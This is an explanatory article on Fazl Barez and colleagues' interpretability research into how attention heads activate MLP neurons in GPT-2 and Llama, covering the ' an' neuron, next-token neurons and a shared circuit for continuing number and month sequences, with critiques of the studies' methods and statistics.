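# Fazl Barez's work on how attention heads and MLP neurons interact in transformers

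## Background: attention heads, MLP neurons and the neuron that predicts "an"

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every token that could come next. Inside a transformer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these parts compute by examining a trained model's weights and internal activity. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at the University of Oxford, has co-written several studies since 2023 on how heads and MLPs work together. They cover heads that switch on word-predicting neurons, the continuation of sequences such as "January, February, March", and the addition of numbers.

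### How a transformer predicts a token

The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, uses 1,280 numbers per token. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at that token's position. Each layer then adds to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at one position as

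$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where $h^{l}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $f^{l}$ is the output of its MLP. Since layers add to the vector and do not overwrite it, something that a head contributes in layer 3 can still affect an MLP in layer 20.

A head computes a "query" from the current position and compares it with "keys" computed from that position and the earlier ones. Positions with better matches get more weight. The head then takes a weighted average of "values" from those positions, multiplies it by one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. In the text "the apple tree and picked", for example, only a head can move information about "apple" to the position of "picked".

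An MLP neuron works at a single position. Its input weights $w_{\text{in}}$ hold one number for each number in the residual stream. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results (a dot product), adds a constant $b$, and passes the total through a function called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and squeezes strongly negative ones to nearly zero:

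$$m = \text{GELU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot h + b)$$

The outcome $m$ is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds $m$ times its output weights, $m\,w_{\text{out}}$, to the residual stream.

Attention heads affect neurons through the residual stream. The stream is a sum, so its dot product with $w_{\text{in}}$ is also a sum, with one term for each component that has added something so far. (A normalisation step rescales the stream before the MLP, which changes the size of the terms but still allows the split.) If one head contributes 3 to a neuron's input, another head contributes −1, all other components together contribute 0.5, and the constant is −2, the total is 0.5 and the neuron fires weakly, at about 0.35. Without the first head, the total is −2.5 and the neuron is effectively off. In GPT-2, the heads of a layer add their outputs before that layer's MLP runs, so a head can switch on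 a neuron in its own layer or a later one, but not in an earlier one.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 uses its input embeddings as these vectors. Each dot product is a logit, the token's raw score before the model turns scores into probabilities. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, the model gives it about 7.4 times the probability.

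### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out one task. Rai and colleagues give the example of a text in which the name "Dursley" has already appeared, split into "D", "urs" and "ley". One head records at "urs" that "D" came before it, and when "D" appears again, a second head uses that record to predict "urs".

Researchers find such circuits mostly through interventions such as ablation, in which they replace a component's output with zero or an average value and see what the model can no longer do. If zeroing the second head stops the model from completing "Dursley", the completion depended on that head. But a value of zero may never have occurred in training, so the damage can come from the unusual value rather than the missing information. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*,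 instead used averages from scrambled prompts, such as "8 1 4" in place of "1 2 3", which still contain numbers but not in order.

Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run into another. A researcher might run "The capital city of France is", store the activations, run the same sentence with "Italy", and paste in one stored activation to see how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Patching of this kind finds components that are enough to restore some of a behaviour, whereas ablation finds components that the behaviour needs. Researchers usually measure the effect on the difference between the two logits, here Paris minus Rome, so that a component that raises both equally has no measured effect.

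### A neuron for " an"

The research question behind Barez's work on heads and neurons goes back to a 48-hour hackathon that Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, ran in January 2023. Joseph Miller and Clement Neo took part and wrote up their work on the forum LessWrong as *We found an neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023). They started from the puzzle of how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The right choice depends on the next word, but GPT-2 produces one token at a time, so it has to choose before it has produced that word.

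They struggled to find a suitable prompt for GPT-2 Small, so they moved to GPT-2 Large. Their prompt there was a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64% (the space before the word is part of the token). When "lemon" replaced "apple", " a" became more likely than " an". The two prompts are a good pair for patching because they differ in only one word but call for different articles.

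Miller and Neo ran the lemon prompt and pasted in activations from the apple prompt, first one layer at a time. They scored each patch by the share of the logit difference that it restored:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Here "clean" is the logit of " an" minus that of " a" on the apple prompt, "corrupted" is the same quantity on the lemon prompt, and "patched" is its value after the paste. The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 stood out. The layer 0 MLP seems to matter for almost anything GPT-2 does. The layer 31 MLP recovered 49% of the difference. When its neurons were patched one at a time, neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, so the thousands of other neurons in that layer together added nothing useful on this pair of prompts.

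That is a striking result for one neuron, but it comes from one pair of prompts, as Miller and Neo acknowledged. When a reader wondered whether they had tried many tasks and kept the one that worked, they answered that it was the first thing they had looked at. They also tested the neuron on about 10 million tokens from The Pile, a large, varied text collection. The more strongly the neuron activated, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. But the trend was noisy, so other components probably promote " an" as well. The word " an" occurred 12,000 times in the data but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times.

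### The congruence score

Why should this neuron raise " an" in particular? Its output weights point in nearly the right direction. When the neuron fires with activation $m$, it adds $m\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, and if later layers leave that alone, the logit of token $t$ changes (up to the final normalisation) by

$$m\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot e^{t})$$

where $e^{t}$ is the token's embedding. Miller and Neo called the dot product in brackets the congruence of the neuron with the token. Neuron 892 was far more congruent with " an" than any other neuron was. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, later turned this into a score for each neuron $i$, its highest congruence with any token in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

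$$s_i = \max_{t \in \mathcal{V}} \; w_{\text{out}}^{i} \cdot e^{t}$$

They called such neurons "next-token neurons." The score depends only on the weights, so searching the whole model requires no prompts.

Matching a neuron to a single token can mislead. Miller and Neo searched for neurons that matched a particular token much better than the next-best neuron did, and found neuron 1921 in layer 28, whose token was " though". On the large dataset, its activation tracked " though" much less closely than neuron 892's had tracked " an". The texts that activated it most showed that it also predicts " however", so every case where it fired and the model predicted " however" had counted as a miss. Neurons that favour a set of tokens are not unique to this model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five training runs with different random seeds and found that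 1–5% of neurons recur across them. Some of these neurons predict that the next token does or does not belong to a particular set.

To get cleaner cases, Miller and Neo also required the neuron and the token to be each other's best match. The five pairs that scored highest on this stricter test all showed strong correlations between activation and prediction. They did not know whether congruence measures a neuron's part in a prediction more generally, because several weaker neurons could promote the token together, attention heads could promote it directly, or a later layer could cancel what the neuron had added.

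A reader also objected that the dot product grows with the length of $w_{\text{out}}$, which is partly arbitrary because a neuron with smaller output weights and larger input weights can have much the same effect. Miller and Neo replied that the dot product is what reaches the logit, but granted that a score that also accounted for the input weights might be better. The objection seems right, because congruence measures a neuron's effect per unit of activation, and a highly congruent neuron that seldom fires has little effect overall.

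### What switches the neuron on

All of this concerns the neuron's output. Another reader asked which parts of the model feed into such neurons, and Miller and Neo replied that they had looked at this "very briefly" for the " an" neuron, by following the dot product between the residual stream and the neuron's input weights from layer to layer. It did not start to build up until layer 16, and no single layer stood out, which was partly why they went no further. In the patching, attention around layer 26 had seemed to bring information about "apple" to the position of "picked", but they set attention aside for the rest of the post. Neo, Cohen and Barez return to the question in their 2024 paper, where they study which heads activate a given next-token neuron, and on which prompts.

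In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied how newer models, Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, choose between "a" and "an" after prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". They broke the activity of the MLPs into more interpretable units, called features, and found that features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five often corrected cases where a model had failed. The effect shrank considerably when they froze all the other features, so the word feature works largely through intermediate features that promote the article. The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest, at 0.6 and 1.7 billion, always chose "a". This is consistent with GPT-2's reluctance to predict "an" and with Miller and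 Neo's suggestion that small models fall back on the more common article.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, reached a similar answer with a different method. In three models of one to three billion parameters, they trained a linear map to predict the coming word from the model's state just before the article. In late layers, that word was among the map's top five guesses about 90% of the time. They then shifted the state along one direction that represents whether the coming word starts with a vowel sound, which at best flipped 84–90% of the choices between "a" and "an". The test used only passages where the model had predicted both the article and the next word correctly, so it shows how the model makes correct choices but not how often it makes them.

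Together, the two studies provide good evidence that newer models first predict a likely noun and then use it to select the article. Neuron 892 could well be the last step of this process in GPT-2 Large, but neither study examined that model. Kim and Lee leave the exact circuit to future work. Hanna and Ameisen's method takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the heads attended where they did.

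### Barez's part

Miller and Neo discovered the neuron that predicts "an", and they thank Barez for his comments on their post. Barez and Neo are marked as equal contributors on the 2024 paper, and Shay Cohen is the third author. Barez and Michael Lan are also marked as equal contributors on the sequence paper. Barez wrote about arithmetic with Philip Quirke in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023), and with Quirke and Neo in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024).

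At the time, Barez worked at both Apart Research and Oxford, and the sequence paper and the first addition paper list both affiliations. Around the end of 2023, his homepage described him as a Research Fellow in Oxford's Torr Vision Group and as Co-Director and Head of Research at Apart. He is now a Senior Researcher at Oxford, where he leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab in Information Engineering, according to the University of Oxford's *Fazl Barez* page. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Dr Fazl Barez* page lists Co-Director and Advisor at Apart among his previous posts. The October 2025 version of the addition and subtraction paper gives his affiliations as Oxford and the company Martian.

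## Which heads switch on a word-predicting neuron: the EMNLP 2024 study

GPT-2 Large has a next-token neuron for "as", neuron 4410 in layer 34, which fires strongly whether the word would complete "as early as" or "such as". Neo and colleagues asked whether different attention heads activate such a neuron in different contexts. They found that some heads respond to a particular phrase or usage and activate the neuron only in that context. They presented the work in November 2024 at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing.

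### From the neuron back to the heads

The method starts from the neuron because its role is easier to identify than a head's. A head's output is a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, but a next-token neuron raises the score of a known word, so a head that activates it helps predict that word. Neo and colleagues ranked the neurons by congruence score and took the top 40 in each of the last five layers, 200 in all. They chose late layers because the best-matching neuron for a token is usually there, and they used only neurons whose tokens are whole words.

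They then ran 10,000 prompts from The Pile through the model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. To make these readable, they cut words from the start of each prompt while the neuron kept at least 80% of its original activation. A news article about a new ballpark in Oakland shrank to "while baseball stadiums can come and", with " go" as the next token. They discarded prompts still longer than 100 tokens. The " as" neuron's prompts included "come up for a vote as early as", "photos dated as far back as", "through a mobile app such as" and "whatever he wants so long as". The neuron predicts the final "as", so it fires one token earlier, at "early" or "such".

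For each prompt they computed a head attribution score, the dot product of a head's output with the neuron's input weights. For head $i$ in layer $k$ and neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ it is

$$A_{(i,k),(j,\ell)} = \begin{cases} h_{i,k} \cdot w_{\text{in}}^{j,\ell} & \text{if } k \le \ell \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the term the head adds directly to the neuron's input. It excludes indirect effects, such as the head feeding an earlier MLP that feeds the neuron.

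A head counts as active on a prompt if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean. Because this threshold is relative, an active head pushes the neuron toward firing much more strongly than most other heads do, but the neuron might still fire without it. If the scores of GPT-2 Large's 720 heads followed a bell curve, about 16 heads would pass the threshold on every prompt.

In the "as" example, head 519 was active on "as early as" and "as far back as" but not on "such as" or "so long as". (The paper numbers heads consecutively across layers, so with 20 heads per layer and a count from zero, this would be head 25.19.) To find heads that depend on context, Neo and colleagues kept those that were active on 25–75% of a neuron's prompts. They gave GPT-4 the active and inactive prompts and asked it what made the head active. Its explanation for this head was that the prompt contains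 a phrase referring to an approximate range.

### Scoring the explanations

A plausible explanation can still be wrong, so they tested each one on 10 new prompts that strongly activated the neuron, taken from a separate part of The Pile. GPT-4 saw the explanation and one new prompt at a time, and predicted whether the head would be active. With the "approximate range" explanation, it should answer yes for "prices start at as little as" and no for "internet giants, such as" and "membership perks, as well as", although the last prompt has the same "as … as" form as the first.

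They compared GPT-4's answers with the head's real activity and combined the results into a head explanation score:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP} + \frac{TN}{TN+FN}\right)$$

Here $TP$ counts the prompts where GPT-4 correctly answered yes, $FP$ those where it wrongly answered yes, $TN$ those where it correctly answered no and $FN$ those where it wrongly answered no.

The text describes this as the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, but the printed formula uses different denominators. The true positive rate divides $TP$ by the number of prompts on which the head was active, $TP+FN$. The formula instead divides $TP$ by the number of times GPT-4 answered yes, $TP+FP$, and $TN$ by the number of times it answered no, $TN+FN$. Suppose a head is active on six of the ten prompts, and GPT-4 answers yes to two of those six and no to the other eight prompts. Then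 $TP=2$, $FP=0$, $FN=4$ and $TN=4$. The printed formula gives (2/2 + 4/8)/2 = 0.75, while the description gives (2/6 + 4/4)/2 = 0.67.

Neo and colleagues probably computed the printed version. They say that if GPT-4 never gives one of the two answers, leaving one fraction undefined, they use the other as the score. Only the printed formula can produce an undefined fraction, because they had already removed cases in which all ten prompts were active or all were inactive. Using the remaining fraction can also give a useless explanation a high score. If a head is inactive on seven of the ten prompts and GPT-4 answers no to all ten, the score is 0.7, whereas the average of the true rates would be 0.5.

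A single score is also noisy because it is based on only ten prompts. In the example above, one more wrong yes would lower the printed score from 0.75 to 0.55. The averages over many heads are more informative.

### What the heads respond to

In one of the clearest examples, neuron 364 in layer 31 predicts "number", and two heads activate it in different contexts. One responds to rankings, as in "peaked at number one", and the other to identification numbers, as in "mobile number" or "passport number". The ranking head has index 519, as does the head in the "as" example, so one head may activate several next-token neurons, a question Neo and colleagues leave to future work.

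In GPT-2 Medium, two heads activate the same "day" neuron, one in phrases like "it may one day" and the other in "present-day" or "modern-day". In GPT-2 Small, a head activates the "then" neuron after an "if" statement in shell scripts. GPT-4 wrote that one head that activates a "way" neuron responds to "all the way" but not to idioms or comparisons. On the eight test prompts the paper prints, GPT-4 correctly separated "all the way" from phrases like "why things are the way".

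These cases support the idea that a neuron can serve as a shared output for several contexts, with a different head detecting each. But they are selected examples, and the average head is much harder to explain.

### How good the explanations are

For GPT-2 Large, the mean score was 0.571 when GPT-4 wrote its explanations from 10 prompts, 0.575 with 20 and 0.565 with 30. Random yes-or-no answers would average about 0.5. Twenty prompts were used because that setting scored highest, though the differences are too small to mean much.

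As a control, Neo and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 random neurons in each of the same five layers. They also applied it to the last three or four layers of smaller GPT-2 models and two models from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. They compared each set of scores with a random baseline using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of values could plausibly come from the same distribution.

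| Neurons studied | Mean head explanation score | p-value against random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (774M parameters) | 0.575 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹² |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 0.610 | 4.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 0.650 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.574 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pythia 160M | 0.621 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| GPT-2 Large, random neurons | 0.558 | – |

The most important difference is small, even though the p-values are tiny. In GPT-2 Large, heads that feed next-token neurons scored 0.575, and heads that feed random neurons scored 0.558. With hundreds of scores, a gap of this size can be statistically significant without being important. The test also assumes that the scores are independent, but heads that feed the same neuron share test prompts. The control therefore gives little reason to think that heads feeding next-token neurons are much easier to explain than other heads.

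The smaller models scored higher, with GPT-2 Small at 0.650. But the paper gives random-neuron scores only for GPT-2 Large, so the higher scores could reflect something about small models in general. Neo and colleagues also cite a skew towards high scores as evidence that the explanations are useful. Four of the five models show this skew, but GPT-2 Medium's scores lean slightly towards the low end.

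Some scores are low because GPT-4 explained the heads poorly. When Neo and colleagues read through its explanations, they found a class of heads that were active only when a phrase was being repeated. One active prompt contained "How many minutes are there" twice. This resembles the "Dursley" circuit, whose second head is called an induction head. GPT-4 missed the pattern and wrote that these prompts have "a more complex context or multiple ideas". In other cases it pointed to their greater length. That length was often a by-product of the truncation, presumably because cutting the first occurrence of the phrase would have reduced the neuron's activation.

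GPT-4 probably failed because each prompt repeats a different phrase, so the active prompts have no words or meaning in common. It was better at finding a shared phrase or topic. A low score can therefore mean either that a head has no clear role or that GPT-4 did not recognise its role.

Newer tools produce better descriptions, at least for neurons. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which input tokens make groups of neurons fire in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and had language models describe the result. A second model then used each description to predict the token scores. Over eight groups, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.774 on average, against 0.779 for descriptions by a human expert. The model-written descriptions had an advantage because the researchers generated 20 per group and kept the best. These correlations are also on a different scale from the head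 explanation score.

### Whether the effect runs through the neuron

The attribution score measures one run of the model, so it does not show what would happen without the head. To test this, Neo and colleagues set the output of individual heads to zero in the three GPT-2 models and measured how far the probability of the neuron's token fell. The probability fell more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it was inactive. The p-values were 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ for Small, 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ for Medium and 2.1 × 10⁻²³ for Large.

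Barez and his coauthors acknowledge that the effects were small. Their plot, which leaves out the outliers, covers changes of up to six percentage points in either direction. They suggest that other heads may respond to the same contexts, or that "backup heads" may take over when a head is missing, as other researchers had seen in GPT-2 Small.

That reply is plausible. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe something similar in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads to change its answer on one prompt. When they stopped the remaining heads from changing where they attended, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. But Neo and colleagues did not test whether backup heads explain their own result, and the effect would also be small if the head contributed little.

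A bigger problem is that zeroing a head removes everything it does. The head may also raise the score of " as" directly or through other neurons, in which case the probability would fall even if neuron 4410 played no part. There is also a simpler explanation for the difference between active and inactive prompts. If a head's output is larger on some prompts, its dot product with the neuron's input weights will tend to be larger there too, and so will the effect of removing the head, whichever components it feeds.

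A better test would remove the head's contribution from the neuron's input only, so that all other components still received the head's output. In the Background's worked example, where one head contributed 3 to a neuron's input, this would mean subtracting 3 from that input. If the probability of " as" then fell by nearly as much as in the full ablation, the head's effect would run mainly through the neuron. If the probability hardly changed, the effect would run mainly through other paths.

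Two later papers report tests of this kind. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) patches only the path from one head to one later component, and finds that the heads it studies write mainly to MLPs. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, intervenes on a head and measures how much each neuron's contribution to the answer drops. According to the paper, ranking neurons by how strongly they activate produces many false positives, because other parts of the model may filter out what a strongly active neuron writes.

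Without such a test, we don't know how much the neuron contributes to the drop in the token's probability when the heads are removed. Neo and colleagues do give good evidence that some heads activate next-token neurons more strongly in particular contexts, and that removing those heads makes the token slightly less likely in those contexts.

### Peak activations and the interpretability illusion

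The study covers only the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, that activate each neuron most strongly. Neo and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a neuron also fires at moderate levels and different heads may drive it then.

The study is open to what researchers call the interpretability illusion, in which the texts that most strongly activate a neuron can suggest a clear meaning in one dataset and a different meaning in another. Neo and colleagues give two reasons why they may have avoided it. First, next-token neurons are more likely to behave consistently because they predict the same token in every context. Second, The Pile combines many kinds of text, and the prompts for each of the 50 neuron–head pairs they tabulate came from at least two of its component datasets (three to five for 37 of the pairs). Neo and colleagues grant that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's strongest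 activations occurred only in one kind of text.

The second reason is stronger. A neuron's inputs can vary even when its output is fixed, and the explanations are about the inputs. The output is not always fixed either, since Miller and Neo's " though" neuron also predicts " however".

Truncation may also hide part of the context. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers. Deeper neurons depend increasingly on text further back. Cutting a prompt down to a short phrase is designed to keep most of the activation, but the discarded text may account for up to a fifth of it.

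Working from a model's weights avoids some of these problems. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) used the weights and a single sample text to estimate how much six first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small contribute to neurons in that layer. He found a neuron that distinguishes Commonwealth from American spelling and vocabulary, even though it never fired on the sample text. On 1,000 other texts, the median correlation between estimated and true contributions was 0.95. But the calculation relies on heads that spread their attention widely, and it covers only the first layer, whereas the next-token neurons are in the last few layers.

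Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, also worked from the weights, but in all layers. For each head, they computed how strongly attending to one token promotes another, for example how strongly attending to "France" promotes "Paris". They then had GPT-4o describe the strongest pairs, which gave descriptions for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The method shows which tokens a head promotes, but not which neurons it feeds into.

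### Later ways of tracing heads into MLPs

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used the same kind of head-to-neuron dot product without citing the EMNLP paper. They studied how Gemma 2B, a small Google model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. They began with pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and used activation patching to find the components that mattered. Head 13.7 had the largest effect among the heads, and neuron 2069 in the same layer contributed most within its MLP. The dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. Positive activation of the neuron promotes words like "are" and "were", and negative activation promotes "is" and "has". (Gemma's neurons, unlike GPT-2's, can take large negative values.)

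They then found the direction in which the head's output varied most on English sentences. Adding this direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences turned singular verb predictions into plural ones, and subtracting it did the reverse. This is stronger causal evidence than a small drop in probability, because the intervention changes the answer predictably. It does not isolate the effect of neuron 2069, because other neurons also receive the head's output.

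Kamath and colleagues trace links between features rather than single neurons. They calculate how much each head contributes to the link from a source feature $s$ at one position to a target feature $t$ in the next layer:

$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

The $a$ terms are the features' activations and the $v$ terms their directions in the residual stream. $O_h V_h$ is the transformation head $h$ applies to the information it copies, and the last factor is how much it attends from the target's position to the source's. Their method also breaks the head's attention score into pairs of features, one at each position, which helps explain why the head attended there. The head attribution score cannot do this, because it uses only the head's output.

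One of their examples is the repeated-phrase pattern that GPT-4 missed. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The heads that carried this information attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the part of these heads that determines where to attend, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

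Single neurons also remain a usable unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), by the same team as *ADAG*, reports that neuron activations give small circuits, about as compact as those built from features.

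## One circuit for numbers, number words and months

Neo and colleagues found cases where different heads activate the same neuron in different contexts. Lan and colleagues looked for reuse on a larger scale in a paper at the same 2024 conference, asking whether a model uses the same components to continue "1 2 3", "one two three" and "January February March". Each sequence follows the order of the counting numbers ("one" and "January" both come first), so one counting mechanism could in principle continue all three.

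### How the search worked

The main experiments used GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. A typical prompt gave four people the numbers 2 to 5 in turn and ended with "Craig born in 5. Elizabeth born in". The prompts for number words and months used the same templates, and each task had 1,536 prompts. Because the prompts include names, the model has to pick out the sequence members from the other words.

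Lan and colleagues measured performance as the logit of the next member (here "6") minus the logit of the last one shown ("5"). A model that only repeats the last number therefore scores below zero. They expressed each result as a percentage of the intact model's score.

The search begins with every component in the circuit and works backward from the last layer. It replaces one component at a time with its average activation on the scrambled prompts. If performance falls below 80%, the component stays in the circuit. Otherwise it remains ablated while the search continues. The search then sweeps forward from the first layer and keeps alternating directions until a sweep removes nothing. A similar procedure then prunes the connections between components.

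The result can depend on the order of removal. If two heads do the same job, the search can remove the first but must then keep the second. The method therefore finds one circuit that is good enough, and others may exist. Lan and colleagues found several that performed about equally well, though the most important heads appeared in most of them.

The circuits for the three tasks overlapped but were not identical. The number-word circuit kept 87% of performance on numerals and 104% on months, but the months circuit kept only 44% on numerals and 32% on number words. For comparison, Lan and colleagues ran the three tasks on a circuit that other researchers had found for a different task, working out who receives something in a sentence. That circuit contains 26 heads and all 12 MLPs, but none of the four heads in the proposed sequence circuit. It scored between −7% and −16%, so the MLPs cannot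 continue a sequence without suitable heads.

### The proposed circuit

Heads 1.5 and 4.4 (head 5 in layer 1 and head 4 in layer 4, counting from zero) come first and detect sequence members. Lan and colleagues tested them on a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order. In head 1.5, months attended to earlier months and numerals to earlier numerals. In head 4.4, only the months did this, which suggests that this head responds to members in consecutive order. Names did not attend to other names in either head.

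Head 7.11 then moves the information to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. From that position, the head attends to the sequence members, with more weight on recent ones. Head 9.1 attends strongly to only the most recent member, and MLP 9 produces the next member.

The table gives the drop in performance after removing each head, first from the pruned circuit and then from the intact model.

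| Head removed | Numerals (circuit / intact model) | Number words (circuit / intact model) | Months (circuit / intact model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% / 5% | 79% / 92% | 52% / 30% |
| 1.5 | 28% / 14% | 19% / 38% | not in circuit / 13% |
| 4.4 | 33% / 13% | 34% / 52% | 73% / 54% |
| 7.11 | 42% / 47% | 45% / 62% | 45% / 47% |
| 9.1 | 35% / 9% | 28% / 30% | 43% / 44% |

A large drop does not mean that a head helps with counting. Head 0.1, for example, responds to repeated tokens of any kind, and these prompts repeat "born in" several times. The two figures in each cell can differ a lot. Removing head 9.1 from the intact model causes a drop of only 9% on numerals, perhaps because other components take over.

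### Does a successor head do the counting?

Head 9.1 is what Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) called a successor head in *Successor Heads*. To test a head, they ran a single token, such as "Monday", through the embedding, the first MLP and that head, and converted the result directly into logits. The head passes if "Tuesday" scores higher than any other day. A successor head passes for more than half of the tokens in a set that includes numbers, days, months and letters. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

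Even this short path uses an MLP. In Pythia 1.4B, the first MLP gives a shared feature to tokens whose places in their sequences end in the same digit, such as "2", "32" and "February". When the researchers replaced the feature for 5 with the feature for 7 in the representation of "fifth", the head promoted "eighth".

The test shows that a head can turn a token into its successor, but it gives the head the right token and leaves out the rest of the model. In a real prompt, other components have to find the latest member of the sequence, and later components can strengthen or override what the head writes. Gould and colleagues note that they showed a successor head to be necessary for only one task, continuing numbered lists.

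Lan and colleagues used a looser test, in which the next member only has to be among the head's top five tokens. Head 9.1 passed for 87% of the numerals from 1 to 97, against an average of 3% across all heads. Given a month, it does not produce the next one. Its top tokens for "August" include "eighth" and "ninth", so another component has to supply "September".

That component may be MLP 9. Lan and colleagues write that removing it cuts performance by more than 90%, but their appendix reports smaller drops of 71% for numerals and 84% for both number words and months. They also used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream into token scores after each layer. For "8 9 10 11", the top token was "11" after layer 8 and "12" after layer 9. The prediction changed from the last member of the sequence to the next at layer 9 in 99.7% of numeral prompts, 97% of month prompts and 91% of number-word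 prompts. For "six seven eight nine", the top token was "10" after layer 9 and became "ten" only after layer 11, so the correct number appeared before the correct format.

The logit lens, however, cannot show whether MLP 9 or head 9.1 causes the change, because it gives one reading per layer and the head adds its output just before the MLP does. The ablations are more informative. On numerals, removing MLP 9 lowers performance by 71%, while removing head 9.1 lowers it by 9%. On months the gap is smaller, at 84% against 44%. Lan and colleagues conclude that MLP 9 is mainly responsible for finding the next member, and that head 9.1 may strengthen the answer or act as a backup. This seems right for numerals, but on months MLP 9 may depend on the head's output, and the two could well be steps of one calculation.

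### Similar heads in Llama-2-7B

The same search in Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 1,024 heads, found heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17. Removing 20.17 from the circuits lowered performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months. Removing either of the other two heads lowered it by between 13% and 29%.

Head 5.25 resembles GPT-2's head 4.4 because it links sequence members only when they are in order. Head 20.17 resembles GPT-2's head 9.1 because it attends to the latest member and has a successor score of 33%, compared with an average of 0.5%. Lan and colleagues could not tell what head 16.0 does. They also found no counterpart to GPT-2's MLP 9, since the model needed most of its MLPs for the task. The evidence for a similar circuit in Llama is therefore about the heads, and there is little evidence of where the model finds the next member.

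Matching heads by where they attend is also risky. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for successor heads in three models with about a billion active parameters by checking for attention to the current item, the usual sign of such a head. In two models, the best candidates put at least 78% of their attention on that item. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate put 91% on the previous token, although the model continued sequences about as well as the other two.

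### Do the tasks share a mechanism?

Lan and colleagues then tested whether the sequence heads also matter for other mathematical prompts. For each of the three tasks, they set all the heads in the Llama circuit to zero and counted how many of 50 prompts of each type the model now got wrong. For comparison, they zeroed 50 random sets of 100 heads.

| Prompt type | Failures without a sequence circuit's heads | Failures without 100 random heads |
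|---|---|---|
| Sequences in steps of 1 | 96–100% | 3% |
| Sequences in steps of 2, 3, 10 or 100 | 96–100% | 4–28% |
| Double-digit addition | 98–100% | 33% |
| Double-digit subtraction | 92–96% | 20% |
| Single-digit addition | 46–92% | 16% |
| Single-digit subtraction | 46–74% | 12% |

The differences are large, and set size does not explain them, because each sequence circuit has only 80–90 heads. But the comparison is weak, since Lan and colleagues chose the sequence heads because removing them does damage, whereas most random heads do little. The random sets also excluded the 16 heads common to all three circuits, which are probably among the most important. Some of those 16 may do general work that almost any prompt needs, such as attending to the previous token.

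A better control would zero the sequence heads and test the model on something unrelated, such as capital cities. Another would zero an equally important set of heads from an unrelated task and test the model on arithmetic. The paper reports neither for Llama. Without these controls, the failures could mean that sequences and arithmetic share a mechanism, or that zeroing the heads damaged the model more generally. Lan and colleagues say in their limitations section that more rigorous statistical tests would improve the study.

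In one example, when asked to list the months, the model without its months heads wrote "1. January 2. February 2. February 3. March 3. April". It could still produce month names in a numbered list but had trouble moving on to the next item, which suggests that the damage is not completely general.

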